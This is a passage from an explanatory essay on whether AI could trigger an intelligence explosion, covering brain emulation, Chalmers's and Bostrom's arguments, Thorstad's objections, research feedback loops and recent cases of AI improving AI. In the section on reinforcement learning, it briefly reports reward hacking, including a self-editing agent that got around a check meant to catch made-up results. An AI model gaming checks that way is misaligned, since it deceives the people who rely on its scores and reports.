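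The most important missing detail for an intelligence explosion is learning. A brain changes its connections as it learns, so an emulation with fixed connections could not remember in the afternoon an experiment it ran that morning. It might pass a short conversation test and still be useless as a researcher.

Schons's optimistic guess is that a human brain could be emulated by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. This assumes that emulation of a small animal succeeds first, and he adds that it could easily take another 20 to 50 years. Some projects try to model the human brain more directly. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a plan to train a model on five years of new data. But a model can learn to reproduce recordings without reproducing what caused them, in which case it would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

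### Copies and speed

Suppose researchers solve all these problems and emulate the brain of a good AI researcher. A company with enough computers could then copy the file and have a thousand such researchers. They would think faster on faster computers. The company could also save an emulation when it was rested and return it to that state whenever it got tired, although each restart would erase whatever it had learned since the save.

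In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson analysed how such workers would affect an economy. He assumes that people can copy emulations but don't understand them well enough to improve them much. Employers would then train emulations of a few hundred outstanding people and copy them without limit, and competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of the computers. Since factories can make computers much faster than families can raise workers, the labour force could grow as fast as industry could build. Hanson estimated that the economy might double every month or so and that a typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a person. These changes would be an enormous break with history, but they don't require anyone to become more intelligent.

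The first emulations would probably be far from this. Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest model neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs. If each GPU rents for $2 an hour, an hour of thought would cost $40,000. To match a researcher who costs $100 an hour, the price would have to fall 400-fold, which would take about 17 years if it halved every two years. Speed is also a problem, because the chips in such simulations spend most of their time waiting for data from one another. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a person would have to be 120,000 times faster than the Fudan simulation.

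Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Hanson's economy depends on copying particular people with valuable skills. A generic emulation would lack those skills, so someone would have to educate it first.

### Faster minds and better minds

Chalmers calls a method of making intelligent systems *extendible* if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Having children is not extendible, since doing it better does not produce ever more intelligent children. Emulation is not extendible either, because improving the method only brings the copy closer to the original, and a perfect copy of a person is exactly as intelligent as that person. Developers who build AI from scratch are not trying to match an original, so they can keep looking for changes that raise performance.

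Emulation would make experiments on minds easier, though such experiments would raise obvious moral problems. Researchers could alter one copy, test it against an unaltered one and undo the change if it did harm. They might find improvements that way. But a brain has billions of interacting parts, and researchers could run an emulation without knowing which parts to change.

Speed can grow without any such discovery. Suppose emulated chip designers need two years of their own experience to double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years, which is a finite-time singularity in speed. But if each new chip also takes six months to manufacture, ten doublings take nine years, and no later doubling takes less than six months. By then the designers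 think about a thousand times faster than a person but are no more intelligent than when they started.

Vinge doubted that speed alone would amount to much, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because they write down what they learn and build on it. A society of human-level minds that did a thousand years of research in one calendar year could discover a great deal, perhaps including a method of making minds that could be improved to make smarter ones. An intelligence explosion could follow, but it would depend on that discovery and on whether improvements came faster than they got harder to find.

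### When emulation would matter

A working emulation of a human brain would be very strong evidence that a computer can do any intellectual work a person can. A working emulation of a fly brain would be much weaker evidence of this, and would mainly suggest that the method works. Either result would bear on whether machines can reach the human level, but critics such as Thorstad mostly dispute claims about growth after that point.

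Emulation would matter more as a source of research labour if other kinds of AI stalled before they could do research. In that case, an emulation that could learn and was inexpensive to run would suddenly and greatly increase the number of AI researchers. This could start an intelligence explosion that would otherwise not happen, if the extra research produced large enough gains.

If other AI learns to do research first, emulation adds almost nothing to the case. Companies would already have AI researchers they could copy and speed up, built by a method that people had been improving all along. This order seems more likely, because even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is more than twenty years away. AI might bring that date forward, but Schons doubts it would do so by much, because preparing and imaging brain tissue takes time that faster thinking cannot remove. He took up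 the subject hoping that emulation could make advanced AI safer, but says the speed of AI development has made him less sure of that.

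## Must machines that design better machines lead to an intelligence explosion?

I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Part of this argument is sound. If people designed the machine, and it is better at design than any person, then it can design a better machine than people can, and therefore one better than itself. If that successor is a better designer still, the same reasoning applies to it, and so on.

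But Good didn't say how much better each machine would be. The improvements might be large, or so small that thousands of them add up to very little. His conclusion needs further premises about their size and about whether a more intelligent machine is a correspondingly better designer.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), David Chalmers repeats a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences that makes the gap in Good's argument obvious. A superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This reasoning has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would expect the explosion. A teacher who is 10% better probably does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any pupil can learn.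 Machines may escape the limits of the brain, but we still need a reason to think that a 10% better machine designs machines that are 10% better.

### The argument in numbered steps

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

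1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers's timetable is much more cautious than Kurzweil's. Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them.

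The time limits help answer Robin Hanson's objection that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting because human intelligence is rising anyway and would get there eventually. IQ scores, for example, have risen by about three points per decade. Chalmers answered that this would add only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the difference between a mouse and a person.

Chalmers gives two grounds for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the appeal to evolution. If intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would still see that evolution had produced them, so our own existence is poor evidence that the process is easy to repeat. Because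 of this objection, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

He bases the second premise on extendible methods. If developers create human-level AI with a learning algorithm, they will probably soon find ways to improve the algorithm or train it for longer. The argument could fail if humans were at a peak of possible intelligence, but it would be surprising if evolution had stopped exactly there.

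The third premise asserts the intelligence explosion. Chalmers supports it with the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people score 100 on some scale and can build a machine that scores at most 110. That machine is 10% more intelligent than we are, so according to the thesis it can build one that is 10% better than our best, with a score of 121. The next can build one that scores 133, and the 49th machine in the line is more than a hundred times as intelligent as a person. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, and for enough generations to reach AI++.

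Chalmers also lists ways the argument could fail. There may be a ceiling on intelligence not far above us, or people may be unable to build the first machine that surpasses them. The gains may shrink from one generation to the next, which he considers perhaps the most serious of these structural obstacles. The ability that explodes may be useless for anything else. Or people may be able to build such machines but never do so, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources or a lack of will.

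Chalmers thinks lack of will, including deliberate prevention, is the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees that it is the most likely reason but does not consider it very likely. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government might prevent the development of AI+, they thought it would not, because another country would then probably build it first.

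### Gains that shrink

The table shows four ways in which every machine could design a better one. In each case, people score 100 and the first machine scores 110.

| Gain in each generation | 10th machine | 50th machine | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the level reached | 259 | 11,739 | None |
| 10 points | 200 | 600 | None |
| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 points and so on (10 divided by the number of the generation) | 129 | 145 | None |
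| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 points and so on (half the last gain) | 119.98 | Just under 120 | 120 |

In the bottom row, the gains never add up to more than 20 points. (If the figures are percentages of the level already reached, the ceiling is about 121.) The AI researcher Toby Walsh used a similar series in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) to show that a system could improve itself infinitely many times without ever becoming more than twice as intelligent. In the third row, the gains also shrink towards zero, but there is no ceiling, although adding 100 points takes more than 12,000 generations. So improvement can continue without limit even when the gains shrink, but it may be too slow to count as an explosion.

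Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, objected to Chalmers's argument on the grounds that the gains might shrink. Chalmers replied that he had defined his sequence so that each machine surpasses its creator by at least a fixed amount, which rules out the bottom rows of the table. His reply is logically correct, but the definition doesn't show that each machine could build one that much better. The argument therefore still depends on the proportionality thesis.

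Even the top row doesn't determine how fast intelligence grows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that step-by-step growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the gains add up to infinity and the times taken by the generations add up to a finite total. With 10% gains and a year per generation, growth is only exponential, and a hundredfold gain takes 49 years. With a month per generation, it takes about four years. Chalmers gets his short timescale by separately assuming that the machines will run on hardware much faster than our brains.

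In support of the proportionality thesis, Chalmers suggests that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10%. He points out that the gap in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

Thorstad has two good objections to this. First, Turing worked at the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so his success is weak evidence of what the fortieth generation of machines would find. Second, many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, which suggests that greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. We could talk only about design ability, but then it is strange to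 call the difference between Turing and an average person small, since his work is evidence that it was large.

Chalmers did not claim to have settled the matter. In his 2012 reply to the 26 commentaries on his paper, he said that the success of his arguments might largely depend on the proportionality thesis, and called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentaries focused on that thesis.

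### Design effort and resistance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom separates two things that the proportionality thesis combines. As Thorstad presents it, his account is a simple equation:

Rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, measured by the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. An intelligence explosion requires a long period of high optimisation power and low recalcitrance.

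Bostrom expects high effort because the system will contribute to its own design, and he supposes that its contribution is proportional to its intelligence. He gives several reasons to expect low resistance. After the first brain emulation works, engineers could quickly simplify it and make it faster. An AI system that has learned from a small collection of texts could then read the whole Library of Congress. Developers could buy more hardware. Researchers might be missing only one insight. Or an AI system might become good enough at general reasoning to start improving itself, which would speed up progress.

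Thorstad accepts that emulations, reading and hardware could bring rapid gains at first, but sees no reason to think the gains would last long enough. He notes that humanity as a whole already has the Library of Congress, and that it has brought us only limited gains. He thinks that appealing to a single insight or to the turn to self-improvement merely restates the hope behind the hypothesis. His objections seem fair, since Bostrom's reasons make a growth spurt plausible, but the spurt could end well before machines far surpassed us.

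The assumption about effort is also open to question. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a defence of the hypothesis by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, a critic argued that running two AI systems is not like hiring two researchers, because identical systems share the same blind spots. The co-author asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones, while a company that kept hiring would have to accept less and less able people. The critic agreed that a few copies would increase output roughly in proportion, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory". Both may be right, because a few copies could be worth as much as new colleagues even if the millionth added very little.

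If effort is proportional to intelligence and resistance is constant, Bostrom's equation gives only exponential growth. To get faster growth, he assumes that resistance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so a system that is twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for the next unit of improvement. The rate of improvement is then proportional to the square of intelligence, and growth is hyperbolic, meaning that intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time (a finite-time singularity). He justifies this assumption by supposing that capacity has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity) and improvements in software.

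Thorstad replies that sustaining Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort, so the effort was not constant. He adds that doubling hardware is not the same as doubling intelligence.

The growth in research effort is weaker evidence against Bostrom's model than it seems. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies capacity by about 3 million. The yearly gain in capacity was therefore about 3 million times larger at the end, for 18 times the effort, so resistance per unit of capacity had fallen by a factor of about 165,000. If hardware capacity measured intelligence, and effort grew in proportion to it, Bostrom's equation would still give hyperbolic growth. If instead each doubling of hardware adds one unit of intelligence, the yearly gain stayed the same while effort rose eighteenfold. Resistance then also rose eighteenfold, and growth would be much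 slower than exponential. The history of chips therefore favours Bostrom or Thorstad depending on how we convert hardware into intelligence.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad's wider case is that advocates of an intelligence explosion have the burden of proof and have not met it. He gives five reasons, but he does not claim that an explosion is impossible.

Thorstad first argues that growth that accelerates until machines exceed us as far as we exceed mice would be extraordinary, so we should give it a low probability until we have very good evidence. Davidson and his co-author respond by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly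 change AI capabilities in a short time, in ways that matter for safety. Both positions are reasonable, but anyone who holds them concedes part of Thorstad's point. He denies that growth would continue over many orders of magnitude, and someone who defends a smaller and faster change can agree with that.

His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar bought roughly half as much growth. Thorstad adds that machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems, not the researchers.

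Returns to research may well diminish, but growth can still accelerate because better AI, unlike better wheat, may do research on its own improvement. Suppose that each doubling of capability doubles the research effort available, and that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. After twenty doublings, the work needed for the next one has grown about 3,300-fold, while the effort available has grown about a millionfold. If each doubling instead took 2.5 times as much work as the last, the work needed would have grown about 90-millionfold, and progress would have slowed greatly. Thorstad is right that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles, but the growth in research effort also compounds.

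Some defenders of the hypothesis accept diminishing returns and, as Thorstad himself notes, build them into their models. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a response to Walsh, even quotes Roman Yampolskiy's earlier remark that the law of diminishing returns "quickly sets in" for self-improving systems. So refuting the hypothesis requires comparing how fast returns diminish with how fast research effort grows, not just showing that returns diminish.

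Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If programmers can speed up only the parts of a program that take nine-tenths of its running time, the whole program can become at most ten times faster. Similarly, faster thinking would not by itself open a mine or build a chip factory. But the limit depends on what share of the time goes to work that can't be sped up. If that share were only 1%, the program could become up to a hundred times faster, and researchers might later find ways to shorten that 1%. We need to know which parts of AI research are hard to speed up and how much of the total time they take.

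His fourth reason is that every process runs into physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip plants cost billions. Chalmers and Hutter agree that there are physical limits but think those limits are far above the human level. Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to be enough for many generations of AI+. But Thorstad also claims that even if engineers can find a way around each obstacle, progress may slow down while they look for it.

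Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, all fields in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If that is typical, even exponential growth in intelligence would require inputs to grow faster than exponentially.

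Whether progress follows "a straight line" depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This makes Thorstad's evidence weaker than it looks, but it doesn't show that intelligence grows exponentially, since nobody has shown that the odds of winning at chess measure intelligence better than the rating does.

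In the discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a critic similarly objected that ChatGPT needs exponentially more computation for steady gains in accuracy. A co-author replied that copies of an AI researcher would work on many problems at once, so accuracy on a single task is the wrong measure. This is a good answer if research divides easily into separate projects, but extra copies will help much less if the hard part is having one very good idea, as the critic suspected.

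### Is faster thinking more intelligence?

Hutter, a computer scientist who agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis, asks what exactly would explode. He imagines a virtual world that runs on faster and faster computers and whose inhabitants are as intelligent as people. The inhabitants notice no change within their world, because their surroundings speed up along with their thoughts. If they look out at our world, it seems to slow down. We see their lives speed up until we can no longer follow them, and their activity may eventually look like random noise. Speed has exploded, but neither they nor we have observed any increase in intelligence.

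If only the thinkers speed up, and not their surroundings, they have more time to think about each observation, which should improve their decisions. Hutter suspects that this improvement has a limit, because the thinkers have no more information than before.

Chalmers doubted that an explosion would be so hard to notice. He thought there would probably be slower processes to compare it with, and that better algorithms would make a visible difference even if speed did not. He was content to treat whether speed counts as intelligence as a matter of definition, but argued that speed alone could take us close to a singularity. By either definition, a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project would be many levels beyond us.

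That example needs a speed-up of about 160 million times, and faster thinking would not have built the Manhattan Project's huge factories in a second. Still, the feedback between AI and AI research depends on how many useful results the researchers produce per year, whether or not we call faster thinking intelligence. Speed can increase that number until something else limits them.

### Can intelligence have a ceiling, or a scale?

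Hutter had earlier helped define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this definition into a formal measure that runs from zero to one. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, though no real computer could run it. Because the measure has a maximum, an explosion seems at first to be impossible.

In a world that contained only noughts and crosses, players could easily learn a perfect strategy, and once they had learned it, thinking faster would not make them play better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every possible game takes an impractical amount of computation, so players could keep getting closer without reaching it.

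However, changing the scale can remove the ceiling. If a chess program's score is *I*, with perfect play at 1, we can measure its intelligence as 1/(1−*I*) instead. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, so a program that barely improves on the first scale gets ten times better at each step on the second. Hutter doubts that this would be a real explosion, but he allows that a tiny lead near the top of the scale might decide who survives, as a fraction of a second decides a race. He thinks people are probably far from the ceiling, though he can't rule out that we are already close to it.

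Chalmers had already noticed that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. For example, if intelligence grows by 10% per generation, its logarithm rises by the same amount each time, so the percentage gains in the logarithm keep shrinking. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that match our intuitive sense of how intelligent something is. That sense is fairly reliable for comparing a mouse with a person, but it's hard to see how we could use it to judge whether a machine far beyond us is 5% or 10% more intelligent than its predecessor, which is what the proportionality thesis requires.

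Intelligence may not be a single quantity. Hutter refers to a collection of more than 70 definitions of it, and someone can be excellent at calculation and poor at judging people. Chalmers responds by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument needs only one ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at creating systems with that same ability, and a second ability that we care about and that rises with the first. If programming ability explodes, the second ability does too.

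This is an improvement, and it also deals with Walsh's complaint that believers in a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence, because we can now choose an ability of the second kind from the start. But anyone making the restated argument has to show that the two abilities rise together, and the ability to program may be only loosely related to, for example, the ability to run a government. Chalmers replies that very good designers could build other systems with the abilities they lack themselves, though he still considers it an open question how closely such abilities are related.

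Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be biased towards human concerns. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least track something people care about, so an explosion in it would be enormously important. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create machines of a higher computational class, and so can never create AI++. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein could all belong to the same class, which leaves plenty of room for greater intelligence.

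So we can drop "intelligence" and ask about a specific ability, such as the ability to do AI research. When that ability rises by 1%, by what percentage does useful research effort rise? And how much more effort does the next 1% take than the last? Chalmers's proportionality thesis, Bostrom's equation and Thorstad's pond all express assumptions about the balance between effort and difficulty. Philosophical argument can show that an explosion depends on this balance, but not whether the gain in effort outweighs the added difficulty. We can't learn that from Turing's career or the cost of developing better wheat either, so we need data from AI research itself.

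## By what steps would AI improve AI?

Companies make a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models of its time, in a cycle that begins with research questions and ends with a product. AI could improve AI by doing some or all of this work. How soon AI can take over a step depends largely on how easy the result is to check. If ideas can be scored quickly and reliably, an AI system can try thousands of them and keep the best.

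### One cycle of making a model

Suppose a researcher wonders whether a model would learn mathematics better if it saw the easy problems first. Choosing to pursue this question over others is the hardest step to check, because the results may take months and nobody learns what the rejected questions would have led to. An AI system would have to judge which ideas deserve the computing power. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an early 2026 essay from Hyperdimensional, reports that models often failed completely to propose interesting hypotheses. But the essay also describes most laboratory research as slow, tedious work toward small efficiency gains, and inspired questions probably matter less for that.

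The next step is to design and run experiments. The AI system would write the code to train two small models, one of them with the reordered problems, and fix whatever crashed. Experiments use most of a laboratory's computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs used 10%. It's hard to check that a result from a small model will hold for a much larger one, though it's easy to check that the experiment runs.

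In an April 2026 project, Anthropic gave a group of AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

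Someone then has to interpret the results. If the score rises by 1% after the problems are reordered, the gain could be luck, and repeating the experiment is a simple but sometimes expensive way to find out. Deciding whether the gain came from the new order or from something else that changed with it takes more judgement. Anthropic's staff still decide which results to trust.

Next, an AI system would gather and generate data by filtering text from the web, writing practice problems and building simulated tasks. A computer can check a sum or run a program more easily than it can check whether an essay is good. Systems that mark their own work can also go wrong. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?"), gives the example of R-Zero, in which a model sets and solves its own problems. The answers it treated as correct became less reliable as training went on.

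In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. The AI system would have to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Engineers can watch the prediction error fall, so this work is fairly easy to check, but mistakes are costly because the run is too expensive to repeat many times. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the machines, and it found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, when this would normally have taken two or three days.

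The next step is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Here the AI system would design the tasks and the programs that grade them. Scores are easy to compute, but a model can sometimes earn good ones without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code, got around a check meant to catch made-up results. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 concludes that hidden tests and private scoring prevent such cheating better than instructions not to cheat.

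Evaluation has a similar weakness. Short questions with known answers are easy to mark, but an AI system would also have to judge whether the new model does better on work that takes days, and whether it is safe to release. Deployment is easier to check, because engineers can immediately measure how fast and how cheaply a model runs. Meta already uses an AI system, KernelEvolve, for part of this step. It writes low-level code for the models that serve advertisements on the company's sites (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 439*).

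### The feedback loops

Each of these steps can feed back into AI research in one of several ways. The delays in the table are rough.

| Loop | Chain of causes | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Better algorithms → more capable model → better AI researcher → better algorithms | Weeks to months |
| Low-level code | AI writes faster code → the same chips do more experiments and training → more capable model → faster code | Days to months |
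| Training data | AI makes data and tasks → the next model learns from them → it makes better data and tasks | Months |
| Chip design | AI improves a design → factories make the chip → data centres install it → more capable model → better designs | Two or three years |
| Chip production | AI helps to build and run chip factories → more chips → more capable model → better help | Three to five years or more |
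| Revenue | More capable model → more income and investment → more chips → more capable model | Months if chips are available, years if factories are full |

The loops in the first three rows can run in months because their product is a file. A company can test a new algorithm on chips it already owns and then copy it to all of them almost immediately. Training the next model is often the slowest step, and some improvements, such as a better program for the model to work in, don't require it.

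A better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips. The factory builds them layer by layer over months, and a design error can mean starting again. The finished chips then need data centres and electricity. If the existing factories are full, someone has to build another and fill it with some of the most complicated machines in the world. AI might shorten all of this, but much of the time is spent on construction and manufacturing rather than thinking.

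These delays matter because a fast loop can run many times before a slow one finishes once. Suppose a software loop takes six months and each round improves AI by 30%. After three years, six rounds have made AI 4.8 times as good. A chip loop that takes three years would need to produce a 4.8-fold gain in one round to keep up.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine an intelligence explosion in which software improves while the number of chips stays fixed. They count almost everything except the chips as software, including the model's structure, the training method, the data, and the tools around the finished model. Their scenario avoids the wait for new factories, but they accept that a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and that each new generation may take months to train.

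The revenue loop can be faster than factory construction suggests. Investors provide most of the money that AI laboratories spend, so a laboratory can buy chips on the expectation of future income. One company can also get more chips by outbidding others, but for the industry as a whole, more AI eventually requires more chips and therefore more factories.

### How the loops combine

Cunningham and colleagues draw these loops as diagrams. Each arrow runs from an input to something it helps produce, and has an elasticity. In what they call the core loop, one arrow runs from algorithmic efficiency to the capability of AI models, and another runs from capability to the amount of algorithmic improvement per year. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, so the loop contributes nothing if any of them is zero.

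Algorithmic efficiency also affects further improvement directly, because past discoveries can make later ones easier or harder to find, whoever does the research. The strengths of both loops add up to the elasticity of the yearly gain with respect to the level already reached. Acceleration can sustain itself only if this elasticity exceeds 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.8%. The core loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the direct effect is 0.2, the total is 0.6, and each doubling takes about a third longer than the one before. Now suppose that AI becomes much more useful in research, so the 0.8 rises to 1.8, while algorithms remain as hard to improve and the laboratory has the same number of chips. The total becomes 1.1, and each doubling takes about 7%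 less time than the one before.

Including revenue in the diagram adds two routes. Revenue can buy chips to train larger models, which raises capability even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. It can also buy chips for experiments and for running AI researchers, which speeds up the discovery of algorithms. Algorithms, data and three uses of chips now accumulate at once, so adding up the original two loops is no longer enough. Cunningham and colleagues derive a new condition, which is that the contributions of the core loop and the two revenue routes must together exceed 1. Contributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 would be sufficient, although none of them would be alone.

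We can use these sums to work out whether growth would speed up, but not how soon, because two loops with the same strength can have very different delays. If acceleration depended on the revenue routes and chip factories were already running at full capacity, it would probably take years to become obvious.

### What AI has already improved

The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better computer programs. A programmer decides what it should search for and gives it instructions, a program to start from and an evaluator that scores new versions. Language models then propose changes to the code, the evaluator runs and scores the results, and the best correct programs go back into the pool for the next round (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

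Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the system of that name had sped up an important *kernel* in the company's Gemini models by 23%. A kernel is a small program that runs a basic calculation directly on the chip, and this one multiplies large tables of numbers. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped speed up the training of its own components. But the faster kernel reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%. The kernel therefore took up about a twentieth of the training time, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

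AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign work to Google's machines, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power on average. Both gains last, since later models can use them, but they compound only if they also make the next gain larger or quicker to find. Training with slightly less computing power does this a little, by freeing chips for other experiments. But algorithmic efficiency has been tripling roughly every year, according to an estimate used by Cunningham and colleagues, and matching one year of that progress would take about 110 separate savings of 1%.

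More important for the feedback, kernel work that took experts weeks now takes days of automated experiments. This speeds up the search for later improvements too, at least until the kernels get close to their maximum speed.

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to remove unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in its AI chips, called TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, the system also found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own accounts, and they don't include the effect on the speed of a whole chip. A better chip would benefit every model that runs on it, but the next improvement of this kind has to wait for the next chip.

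The gains on individual tasks can look much larger. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that Anthropic's model Fable achieved an 18.71-fold speed-up on a test of kernel writing. In another test, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, so the result is no reason to expect real training to become 52 times faster. Comparing the models with each other is still informative because they all started from the same code.

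AIDE², which the start-up Weco announced in July 2026, comes closer to a full loop. One agent spent eight days rewriting the code of another. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the rewritten agent beat a version that human engineers had been tuning for two years. This gain could compound if the improved agent did the next round of rewriting, and did it better. But Weco claims to have reached only the first of three levels of self-improvement, and some of the speed-ups AIDE² found turned out to be false.

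All these tasks have scores that a computer can calculate. Recursive, a company that builds automated research systems, gives this as a reason for its choice of tasks in its announcement *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. On one task, its system reduced the time needed to train a small language model from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. Successes like these are good evidence that AI can improve parts of AI development that are easy to measure, but much weaker evidence that it can choose research questions, because nobody has a quick way to score those choices.

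### Assistance, full automation and self-rewriting

AI currently assists research. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes it as a system that completes well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states a more ambitious aim, an automated AI researcher. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

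Eth and Davidson define full automation as having AI that could replace any remote worker in a company's research and development, at every stage from forming the question to testing the finished system.

AI could improve AI without any program rewriting itself. Human researchers build better AI without changing their own brains, and AI systems doing research could work in the same way. They would write code, run experiments and train a new model as a separate file, leaving the old model unchanged. The company running them could then give the old model's job to the new one. So the fact that no AI system edits itself well doesn't show that AI research is far from full automation.

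Researchers have also studied programs that rewrite themselves. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Such proofs are almost impossible to find for real software, so current systems try a change, test it, and keep it if the score improves. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this with its own code. Another system, SEAL, writes its own training data and then trains on it.

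In November 2026, researchers at six American universities reported that a model had directly edited its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) says the model had 27 billion weights and was given practice math problems. In each session, it had up to 20 chances to test an edit on itself, and could then submit the edit or withdraw it. In the main series of eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

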